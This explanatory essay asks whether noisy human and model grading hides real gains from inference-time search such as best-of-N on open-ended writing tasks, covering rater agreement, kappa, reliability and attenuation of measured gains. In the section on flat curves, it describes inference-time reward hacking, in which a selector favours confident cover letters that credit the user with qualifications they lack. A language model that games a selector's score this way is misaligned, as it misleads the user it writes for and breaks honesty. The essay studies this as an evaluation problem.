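# Can noisy grading hide real gains from inference-time search on open-ended tasks?

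## How search is run and scored when there is no answer key

Inference-time search, also called test-time scaling or inference scaling, is a family of methods for getting better output from a language model without training it further. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random, so the same request made twice usually produces two different answers. Search takes advantage of this variation by using extra computation when the model is answering a request. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes the basic method, which is to generate many answers and return the best one.

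Search often raises scores on mathematics and programming. On essays, stories, advice and professional documents, which have no answer key, the measured gain is often small or absent. A person or a model has to judge the quality of this work, and may miss a real improvement. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that weak gains can mean either that extra computation does not help or that the way of testing created the apparent limit. The paper is referring mostly to limits on the search itself, such as tight budgets and timeouts, but a grader that cannot detect improvements can also create an apparent limit.

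### One cover letter, sixteen drafts

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model for a cover letter for a hospital job. The system has the model answer the request 16 times, and the resulting letters form the candidate pool. A selector then scores each letter and returns the highest-scoring one, which is the only letter the pharmacist sees.

To find out whether the 16 drafts were worth the extra compute, a researcher has a measuring grader score the returned letter. This grader might be a recruiter, a panel of recruiters or another language model with a scoring guide. The same grader also scores a letter from a system that wrote only one draft. The measured gain is the difference between the two systems' average grades over a few hundred such requests.

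This procedure is best-of-N, with N equal to 16. It involves three quantities that are easy to run together. Write s for the selector's score, m for the measuring grader's score and q for true quality, the thing that both scores are meant to track. The system returns the letter with the highest s. Then:

- measured gain = the average of m(returned letter) − m(first letter)
- true gain = the average of q(returned letter) − q(first letter)

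Nobody observes q directly. A study reports the measured gain, and readers want to know the true one.

The selector may be a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people would prefer, a general language model instructed to judge, or the same model that wrote the drafts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had small models compare every pair of their own stories and returned the story that won most often, then used a different and stronger model, GPT-5.2, to evaluate the result.

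The search budget is the amount of computation the system may use. With best-of-N, the natural unit is N, the number of drafts, but this leaves out the computation used to choose among them. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons for 16 letters and 2,016 for 64. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, therefore ask researchers to count the work of judging as well as writing. McFadyen's group, whose systems work on one problem at length, counts tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

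A researcher can repeat the experiment with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 drafts and plot the measured score against the budget. A plot with no clear rise is called a flat curve.

### Why selecting and measuring are separate jobs

Unlike the letter, a mathematics problem can have an answer key. For example, a chessboard contains 204 squares of all sizes. If a model makes 16 attempts at counting them, comparing each attempt with 204 both picks out the right ones and scores them. Researchers often report the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts is right.

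Someone who needs the answer does not already have it, so a working system has to choose among candidates by other means. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a trained verifier to choose among solutions to competition problems and the known answers to score the result. Selection and scoring can therefore be separate in mathematics too, but the scoring is almost free of error because anyone can check whether an answer is 204. When a curve on such problems is flat, people suspect the model or the selector and hardly ever the scoring. With the cover letter, selection and scoring both require judgement, and each judgement can go wrong in its own way.

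Using one grader both to choose the best answer and to score it is simpler, but it inflates the score. Suppose a grader marks 16 equally good letters with random, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of half a point. The highest mark will be, on average, about 0.9 points above the true level, because the expected maximum of 16 such draws is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who reported that mark would show a large gain even though the letters had not improved. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) connects best-of-N with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

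Grading the returned letter a second time removes the effect of a lucky first grade but not the grader's biases. A model that favors long letters will select them and then score them generously, however many times it grades them. Careful experiments therefore keep the measuring grader out of the search. Hariri's group build this rule into their definitions by excluding the benchmark's scoring measure from the signals available to the selector. But an independent grader may be insensitive to the quality that the selector was good at finding.

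### Voting, revising and searching step by step

Best-of-N is the simplest form of search, and most other forms change either how the system generates candidates or how it chooses one.

Voting chooses an answer without a judge. The system collects many answers and returns the most common one, which works well when answers are short enough to match exactly. Sixteen cover letters will never match word for word, so Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, group answers by meaning and return the most central member of the largest group. A language model grades that answer afterwards but has no part in choosing it. Voting finds the typical answer, which may not be the best one for a task like writing a cover letter.

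In revision, the model reads its own draft and writes another. The pool is the sequence of drafts, and the selector is the rule that picks which one to return. Snell and colleagues treat revision as a way to improve the model's proposals rather than the choice among them.

Step-by-step search scores unfinished work. In beam search, the system writes several possible next steps, keeps the few most promising and continues from those. Lookahead search writes a little further ahead before choosing, to see where each step leads. If the task is to write a letter, both methods need a grader that can tell a good opening paragraph from a bad one before the letter is finished. Hariri and colleagues warn that once the system has dropped every opening that leads to the right answer, no amount of later computation can recover it.

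All of these end in the same place, with one piece of work in front of a measuring grader.

### Four explanations of a flat curve

If the measuring grader gives letters chosen from 16 drafts the same average mark as letters from a single draft, at least four things could explain it.

(1) The pool holds nothing better than the first answer. The model may have written what is in effect the same letter 16 times. Ahmed and Elafifi give the example of a small model asked whether to buy a horse; all 64 replies opened with the same framing and differed only in which considerations they listed. The first letter is a random draw from the model, so if the letters really differ in quality, at least one of the others will usually be better, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy marks was inflated when the letters were equal. The pool therefore holds nothing better only if the letters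 are about equally good, though they may still differ in style and content. This can happen when the task is so easy that every draft is already fine, or so hard that a good draft almost never turns up, and in both cases more drafts change little.

(2) The pool contains a better answer, but the selector does not choose it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that repeated sampling raises the chance that a correct solution is available but does not ensure that the system will choose it. One cause is coarse scoring. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that a judge using whole-number scores often gives the same score to attempts of different quality, so the choice between them depends on something other than quality. If the scores are entirely unrelated to quality, the selector returns a letter at random, which is on average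 as good as the first one.

(3) The search returns a better answer, but the measuring grader's scores don't show it. The recruiters' marks may vary so much between readings that a half-point improvement can't be detected. Or the grader may give every competent letter eight out of ten, so that a good letter and an excellent one get the same score.

(4) The selector rewards a flaw that cancels the gain. Suppose the selector favours letters that sound specific and assured. It will pick well-built letters, but also letters that credit the pharmacist with a qualification the pharmacist does not hold, so the returned letters become both clearer and less honest. Unlike random selection, this selector has more chances to find an extreme case of what it favours when the pool is larger. Khalaf's group separate the score used for selection from the true reward, and prove that under their assumptions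 the true reward in best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise and then fall, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows for standard best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems. Testing only the two ends of such a curve could give equal rewards and make the curve look flat.

This last kind of failure shows up as a flat curve only if the measuring grader marks down the invented qualification. If that grader, like the selector, gives higher scores to confident letters, the measured score rises while the letters get no better.

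The following figures, invented for illustration, give true quality on a ten-point scale. The measured gain is zero in every row.

| Explanation | First letter | Best letter in the pool | Returned letter | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Nothing better in the pool | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (2) Selector misses the better letter | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| (3) Measuring grader does not register the gain | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
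| (4) Selector rewards a flaw | 6 | 8 | 6 (1.5 gained in clarity, 1.5 lost in honesty) | 0 |

In a single study, the selector may capture part of the gain available in the candidate pool, and the grader may then fail to detect most of what was captured.

The table also shows why the phrase "the capability is absent" is ambiguous when applied to a flat curve. It could mean that the model cannot write a better letter however many times it tries, which is explanation (1) alone. It could also mean that this model with this selector does not deliver a better letter, which covers both (1) and (2). A better selector could soon refute the second claim, but it would not help a model whose drafts are all equally good.

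Only explanation (3) describes a hidden gain, where the pharmacist received a better letter but the study didn't report the improvement. When the selector misses the good draft, the pharmacist never receives it. When the selector rewards a flaw, the pharmacist receives a letter that is better in one respect and worse in another, so a mark of "no improvement" is correct.

Ahmed and Elafifi explicitly consider whether their small gain is due to the samples, the rule for choosing among them or the judge, which many studies do not do. They conclude that the samples are responsible. This diagnosis is harder for prose than for mathematics, where a researcher with an answer key can count the right answers in the pool and check whether the selector missed one. For cover letters, a grader has to judge which letter in the pool is best. If the grader cannot tell the letters apart, the pool will appear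 to contain nothing better, and a case of explanation (3) will look like a case of explanation (1).

### Where the documented gains are

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) write that inference-time scaling has largely succeeded in areas such as mathematics and coding, where outputs are easy to verify and a system can therefore choose among many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise reports improvements from generating and comparing several answers in hard mathematics, coding and science. The division is not clean, however. Motwani and colleagues report gains on short fiction that grow with the number of drafts, while McFadyen and colleagues found that much larger token budgets added almost nothing on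 health questions graded against physicians' scoring guides.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Search may actually work better where a quick, exact check exists, because the check is good at selecting among candidate answers. The same check also grades the final results almost perfectly, so gains of equal size would be easier to see in mathematics than in prose.

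## What disagreement between raters does and does not show

Two people who grade the same short story often give it different marks. Sometimes this is because they are too unreliable to notice an improvement from search, but they can also differ because they want different things from a story. Close agreement doesn't guarantee that the marks are right either, since readers may share the same mistake.

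### Two readers of one story

Suppose Ines and Tom grade a ghost story out of ten. Ines gives it 8 and Tom gives it 5.

The difference may be noise, in which case Ines might give the same story a 6 next week. To find out, a researcher can ask both readers to grade it again once they have forgotten their first marks. If each reader's marks vary between 5 and 8, the three-point gap means very little, and it will shrink if the researcher averages several marks from each reader.

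It may instead be taste. The story never explains its ghost, which Ines enjoys and Tom finds irritating. Each of them then gives much the same mark on a second reading, so averaging leaves the gap in place. A new ending that explains the ghost should raise Tom's mark and lower Ines's. (Tom may also just be a strict marker who takes two points off everything. That matters less here, because his strictness affects the old and new versions equally and disappears when the researcher subtracts one mark from the other.)

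A shared bias, by contrast, brings raters' marks closer together, as when Ines and Tom both give long stories higher marks than they deserve. Rereading the stories does not expose the bias, nor does adding a third reader who shares it. To detect it, the researcher has to change only the suspected feature, for instance by padding a story with a page about the weather, and see whether the marks go up.

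These parts show up differently across a large set of stories. The shares below are invented and assume that the four parts vary independently.

| Source of variation in the grades | Share | Same when one reader grades twice? | Same for two different readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Shared leaning | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Personal taste | 20% | Yes | No |
| Noise | 30% | No | No |

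Ines's marks on two occasions correlate at 0.70, the sum of the first three shares. Her marks correlate with Tom's at 0.50, the sum of the first two. The difference of 0.20 is the share due to taste. Neither correlation separates true quality from shared leaning, so a researcher with only these two figures cannot tell that a fifth of the agreement between Ines and Tom comes from their shared leaning rather than from true quality.

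### From percentage agreement to reliability

Percentage agreement is the share of works on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but flattering, since two people guessing between two options will agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters.

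Raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Suppose two recruiters sort two batches of 100 cover letters into "interview" and "reject". The first batch is mixed in quality, and nearly every letter in the second is good.

| | Mixed batch | Strong batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "interview" | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first recruiter does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second recruiter does | 5 | 5 |
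| Both choose "reject" | 45 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the strong batch each recruiter accepts 93 letters, so the two would agree on about 87% even if they picked those letters at random. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories stitched together from fragments of existing text, reports a real case in which human ratings had high observed agreement but a low Fleiss' kappa. The researchers attribute this to lopsided labels.

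Some researchers consider this a defect of kappa. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* compares Cohen's kappa with an alternative and argues that Cohen's kappa makes peer review look less reliable than it is. An editor who wants to know how often two referees reach the same decision can reasonably prefer percentage agreement. But measuring a gain from search requires graders who can tell a good letter from a slightly better one, and the recruiters' 90% agreement on the strong batch is very weak evidence that they can.

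For marks on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form it is:

ICC = variation between works / (variation between works + variation between raters of the same work)

The ICC is high when raters give the same work similar marks and different works different marks. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the works. Those differences need not be in quality. If all the raters reward length, they include differences in length.

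### Agreement on stories, essays and manuscripts

*Art or Artifice?* (2023) turned the criteria of creative-writing experts into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a story's ending feels earned. Ten other experts applied them to 12 stories from The New Yorker and 36 by language models. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzed the marks that three Korean language and literature majors gave to six student essays and 24 by models, on a 100-point scale with 16 criteria. Motwani and colleagues asked annotators to choose between stories their model wrote before and after training. Scientific peer review provides much larger samples, which Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined in a meta-analysis, *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (2010).

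| Work judged | Sample and raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories, 14 expert tests (*Art or Artifice?*) | 48 stories, three experts each | Kappa 0.27 to 0.66 by test, 0.41 on average; correlation of 0.69 for the number of tests passed |
| Short stories, preferred version (Motwani and colleagues) | 500 comparisons, three annotators | 76.8% to 84.8% by pair of annotators; kappa 0.55 |
| Korean essays (Park and Han) | 30 essays, three readers | ICC 0.605 for the total; 0.091 for natural phrasing |
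| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 48 studies, 19,443 manuscripts | Mean kappa 0.17 (26 coefficients); mean ICC 0.34 (44 coefficients) |

Figures in different rows can't be ranked against each other, because a kappa and an ICC of the same size mean different things, but figures within a row can be compared. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* often disagreed about whether a story passed a particular test, but they agreed much more on how many it passed, because adding up 14 answers lets some of the errors cancel.

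The peer-review figures also give a reason to distrust high agreement reported in small studies. Bornmann and colleagues found that reported reliability fell as samples grew, from about 0.40 with 100 manuscripts to 0.34 with 500. They attribute this to publication bias, because a small study is easier to publish if it reports high agreement. Experiments on model-written stories often use a few dozen items, so their agreement figures may be inflated in the same way.

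Grant reviewers also often disagree. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-rater reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 from two studies, but 0.80 from another. The causes of disagreement are hard to identify. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most of the factors they linked to disagreement had only small effects.

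None of these figures measures how much of the disagreement is noise. Measuring it would require the same people to grade the same work twice.

### How consistent model judges are with themselves

A model judge can grade the same pair of answers repeatedly without its earlier verdicts affecting later ones. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used this to measure noise on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark for comparing language models. With the answers and judging instructions fixed, rerunning the judge, GPT-4.1, changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point in 100 because the changes went in both directions. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other.

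Yorke also compared different judges. GPT-4.1 agreed with its own earlier verdicts at a kappa of 0.763, while kappas between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.435 to 0.549. By Ines and Tom's reasoning, a good part of the disagreement between judges is stable, meaning that they consistently reward different things. The comparison is rough because the runs with the other two judges took place months earlier.

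A judge can be consistent and still fail to detect gains. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would never contradict itself. When GPT-4.1 had to give a verdict without reasoning first, reruns changed only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes, depending on the rest of the instructions. But in the basic version of this setup, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

Bias can also make a judge consistent, because a judge that habitually favors one position will tend to repeat its verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and repeated the grading with 16 of them. Average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 on MT-Bench but had the strongest position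 bias of all 21; its choices between the first and second answer were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

Norman and colleagues also report that 85% agreement with human raters on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people had called ties, which probably explains most of the difference between 0.78 and 0.48.

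A judge's verdicts can also conflict when the grading method changes. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers on a five-point scale and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases. Some of these conflicts arise because the scale is coarse. If two answers both score 4 and the judge then prefers one of them, that counts as a conflict.

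*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a judge model's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict, which is a different problem from the one discussed here. Four judge models compared answers to queries from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. They rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five criterion scores left between 26% and 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, depending on the judge and the setting.

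This shows that the judges did not apply the marking guide as written, but not that their verdicts were random. A judge could reach the same verdict on every run even if the guide doesn't explain it. The judge may be responding to something the guide leaves out, just as Tom's marks depend on whether the ghost is explained, even when that isn't on the form.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges barely distinguished between criteria, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. An answer that wins on correctness, completeness and style has therefore not passed three independent tests. They argue that converting verdicts into chess-style Elo ratings hides the incoherence, because the criteria accounted for 99.8% of the variation after the conversion. Part of that jump is probably due to averaging, since each rating summarizes hundreds of verdicts and noise cancels out, but averaging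 would not remove a shared bias.

Disagreement among models is also a poor guide to disagreement among people. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, identified concepts that one language model struggles to convey to another. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of them.

### How much a panel helps

Averaging several raters reduces the errors that are peculiar to each of them. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k raters:

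R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the variance between works unchanged and divides the variance due to individual raters by k. Substituting these variances into the definition of the ICC gives the formula.

For the Korean essays, the last column gives the number of readers that would raise reliability to 0.80, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

| Score | One reader | Average of three readers | Readers needed for 0.80 |
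|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 0.621 | 0.831 | 3 |
| Total | 0.605 | 0.821 | 3 |
| Creativity of content | 0.185 | 0.405 | 18 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 | 40 |

The three-reader values fit the formula perfectly, but only because Park and Han calculated them with it. A real test would need a larger panel, which a researcher could split into groups of three to see how closely the groups' averages agree. The bottom two rows are also very uncertain because, with 30 essays, the margin of error for both single-reader figures includes zero.

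The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It treats taste as one more error. A larger panel therefore measures the average taste of people like its members more precisely, but it cannot remove a leaning they all share. With the invented shares for Ines and Tom, an unlimited panel would remove both individual taste and noise, and true quality would account for 80% of the variation in its average marks (40 out of 50). Unlimited readings by Ines alone would remove only the noise, leaving quality at 57% (40 out of 70). Calling the same model judge repeatedly also removes only the noise.

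Choosing raters differently can also raise reliability, but the reason may be unclear. Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant-review trial in which a few expert readers assessed all the proposals in their own subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, their ratings of the researchers reached a reliability of 0.88. The readers may have judged more carefully or shared more opinions, and either would raise reliability.

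### Why agreement falls among near-equals

Reliability depends on how much the graded works vary in quality as well as on the graders. Suppose Ines's marks contain random error with a standard deviation of one point. If she grades stories whose quality has a standard deviation of two points, her reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If she grades 16 drafts by one model, and their quality has a standard deviation of half a point, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20. Her error is the same in both cases, but the drafts vary less in quality than the stories. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

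Search requires graders to compare answers to one prompt by one model, but many published agreement figures come from sets that mix sources. In *Art or Artifice?*, the New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the three models' stories passed 8.7%, 27.9% and 30.0%. These differences are so large that they could produce the whole correlation of 0.69 between experts. This would happen if the experts agreed on the average level of each source and their individual counts scattered around it by about 2.7 tests out of 14, even if they had no shared view about which of two stories by the same model was better. The experts may well agree to some extent about stories from the same source, but the overall correlation does not establish that.

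The same caution applies to the most encouraging results. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found extremely high agreement about the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. But their work probably varied far more than 16 drafts from one model would.

Studies that directly compare outputs of nearly equal quality find poor consistency. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) reports only "fair" agreement, usually a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, among three annotators who compared 20 pairs of story continuations from the two systems expected to differ least. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high inconsistency when model judges compared similar, high-quality answers from a single model. The result was nearly identical when a different model wrote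 the answers, so the first model's writing style does not explain the inconsistency. In Yorke's experiment, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that another run had scored as exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a wide margin.

Low agreement among near-equals is therefore as consistent with a pool that holds nothing better as it is with a hidden gain.

### What counts as a gain when readers want different things

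Suppose search gives the ghost story a new ending, and 50 of 100 readers prefer the new version. This even split could come from very different opinions of the two versions.

If readers can hardly tell the versions apart and are mostly guessing, about half will change their answer when asked again. This noise could hide a small gain, and more readings would help to find it. If instead 50 readers like an explained ghost and 50 dislike it, almost nobody will change their answer. More readings will keep giving 50%, which is the correct result for the average reader. But half of the readers did receive a story they like better, and a system that knew each reader's taste could have given everyone the version they prefer.

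The strength of the preferences also matters. If the 50 who like the new ending raise their marks by two points and the others lower theirs by one, the average mark rises by half a point while the share who prefer it stays at 50%. A study that reports only win rates would not show this gain.

A similar division appears in the Korean essays. On natural phrasing, one reader scored all four models above the students on average, and another scored all four below them. The third put the students level with GPT-4o and ahead of the other three models. The students lead by 1.18 points out of five in the panel's average, but the three readers do not agree on that order. Each reader marked each essay once, so noise may have contributed, though a reversal across all four models looks more like a difference in taste.

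Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that low agreement of this kind can be a sign of a competent panel because its members represent a wide range of opinion about what makes research valuable. Forcing such a panel to agree would make its grades more reliable by leaving out some of those opinions.

Researchers must therefore specify who a true gain is for before their graders can be right or wrong about it. For the pharmacist's cover letter, the obvious choice is the recruiter who will read it. If that recruiter wants a plain letter and half of the panel measuring the gain prefers a warm one, search could improve the pharmacist's chances without changing the panel's average score.

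## How noise in the final grading shrinks a measured gain

Suppose search has given the pharmacist a better letter, and the graders want the same kind of letter as the recruiter does. Their marks still contain random noise, and its effect on the measured gain depends on the units. If the researcher reports the gain in points, noise makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change its expected size. If they report a standardized effect, a pass rate or a win rate, noise makes the gain look smaller than it is, and grading more letters doesn't correct this.

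### Gains in points

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats every score as a true mean plus a random error that averages zero. For the cover letters, this means that a grade is m = q + e, where e is the grader's error. The measured gain is then:

measured gain = true gain + average of (error on the returned letter − error on the first letter)

The second part averages zero, so if the true gain is half a point, the expected measured gain is also half a point, however noisy the grader is.

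Grading noise widens the margin of error on the measured gain. If the error in each grade has a standard deviation of one point, this noise alone produces a 95% margin of error of about 0.55 points with 25 requests and 0.28 points with 100. A study with 25 requests will often fail to distinguish a half-point gain from zero.

All of this assumes that the grader's errors average zero for both letters. If a grader takes a point off every formal letter and search makes letters more formal, the measured gain will be too low no matter how many requests the test includes.

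### Standardized effects

A standardized effect is a gain divided by the standard deviation of the grades. Researchers use it to compare studies whose graders used different scales. Grading noise doesn't change the expected gain, but it increases the standard deviation, which makes the standardized effect smaller.

Since reliability is a share of variance, the standard deviation of the grades is the standard deviation of true quality divided by the square root of reliability, which gives:

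observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the corresponding result for correlations in 1904, and statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation.

The choice of comparison matters. Suppose Ines's marks contain random error with a standard deviation of one point, and search improves a story by half a point.

| Stories whose spread the researcher divides by | Standard deviation of true quality | Reliability | True effect | Observed effect |
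|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from many sources | 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Sixteen drafts by one model | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The expected gain in her marks is half a point in both rows, but noise shrinks the standardized effect by about a tenth in the first row and by more than half in the second.

A researcher who knows the reliability can recover the true effect by dividing the observed effect by the square root of the reliability. But estimates of reliability are often wrong. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) cites a simulation in which coefficient alpha, a common estimate, could fall as much as 20% below the true reliability. If the true reliability were 0.70 and the estimate 0.56, an observed effect of 0.25 would be corrected to 0.33 instead of 0.30.

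### Pass rates

Some graders only decide whether a letter is good enough to send. Sensitivity is the share of good letters that such a grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad letters that it fails. If a share θ of the letters is truly good, then:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

observed pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

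The second line only rearranges the first. Its last term is the same for both systems and disappears when the researcher subtracts one pass rate from the other:

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the first two equations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With that grader, a true rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 60% to 66%. Both measured rates are too high because the grader passes three in ten bad letters, but the measured gain is only 6 percentage points instead of 10.

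A smaller change takes more data to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study needs about 385 letters from each system with a perfect grader and about 1,013 with this one. Lee and colleagues use answers that people have labeled to estimate the grader's two rates and undo the shrinkage, but the correction here divides the observed change by 0.6, which also widens its error bar.

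The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, which may not hold if search mostly turns near misses into letters that are just good enough. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the letters that were already good but only 30% of the newly good ones, the same rate as for bad letters. The observed pass rate then stays at 60%, and grading more letters cannot reveal the improvement.

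### Win rates

In a head-to-head comparison, the grader reads both letters and picks one. Let a be the grader's accuracy, the probability of picking the better letter, and let w be the share of requests for which search produced it. The searched letter wins when it is better and the grader is right, or when it is worse and the grader is wrong:

observed win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

observed win rate − ½ = (2a − 1) × (w − ½)

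This is the pass-rate formula with sensitivity and specificity both equal to a. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also treats a win rate as a pass rate measured with error, but allows sensitivity and specificity to differ. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor, 2a − 1, for the measured gap between two classifiers (programs that sort items into two groups).

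Nobody observes a directly, but agreement between graders gives an estimate. If two graders are equally accurate, make independent errors and never call a tie, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

2a − 1 = √(2 × agreement − 1)

Expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time in GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Under these assumptions, each expert is about 82% accurate, and a true win rate of 60% appears as 56.5%.

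The number of comparisons needed for 80% power is about 1.96 divided by the square of the observed excess over one half. For a true win rate of 60%, this gives:

| Agreement between two graders | Accuracy of each | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 196 |
| 90% | 95% | 58.9% | 245 |
| 80% | 89% | 57.7% | 327 |
| 71% | 82% | 56.5% | 467 |
| 60% | 72% | 54.5% | 981 |

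### When the assumptions fail

The 82% is probably too high. GDPval's graders could call ties, so its 71% isn't purely agreement between two-way verdicts. They also compared work by models with work by human professionals, and graders tend to agree less when they compare drafts from a single model.

Accuracy also varies from one pair to the next, so estimating it from agreement gives too high a figure. If half of the pairs are so easy that every grader gets them right, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses, two graders agree on 75% of pairs and each is right on 75%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%.

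Shared errors have a similar effect. Suppose that in one pair out of ten, a misleading feature such as length leads both experts to choose the worse letter, and that their errors on the other pairs are independent. Agreement of 71% then implies an accuracy of only 72%, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 54.4%, and the study needs about 1,030 comparisons.

Here the misleading feature favors neither system. If search makes the feature more common, the observed win rate can move in either direction. Suppose a grader picks the better letter 82% of the time when the single draft is better, but only 70% when the letter from search is better. A true win rate of 60% for search would then appear as 49%.

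Some evidence suggests that model judges share errors. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. When three judges from different companies each chose a winner, all three disagreed with the user in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

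But each comparison had only one user's vote. When a user makes an odd choice, all competent judges will disagree with it, even if they share no bias. When results were averaged over many comparisons, all three judges were wrong about which system users preferred in only one of 23 pairs. The 15.8% therefore probably includes a lot of noise from the voters.

### How far noise averages out

Noise averages out if a study has enough prompts. The observed win rate in the GDPval example settles at 56.5% instead of 60%, which is still above 50%, so noise alone can hide a gain only in a study with too few prompts.

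Many studies may be too small to detect real gains when graders make errors. With 200 comparisons and perfect graders, a researcher has about an 81% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. With the 82%-accurate experts, the chance falls to about 45%. The true win rate would have to be about 65% for that study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a result of "no significant difference" would not rule out an improvement that many users would care about.

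Averaging reduces only errors that change from one grade to the next. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that error from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions doesn't shrink as researchers add items. Ordinary error bars ignore this error, so they become more misleading as the study grows. In a safety test with 141 answers, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result.

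Some of this error cancels when we subtract one score from another to get the gain, just as Tom's strictness did. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, notes that scoring systems relative to each other removes the error they all share, but not the part that may vary with the length and format of the answer.

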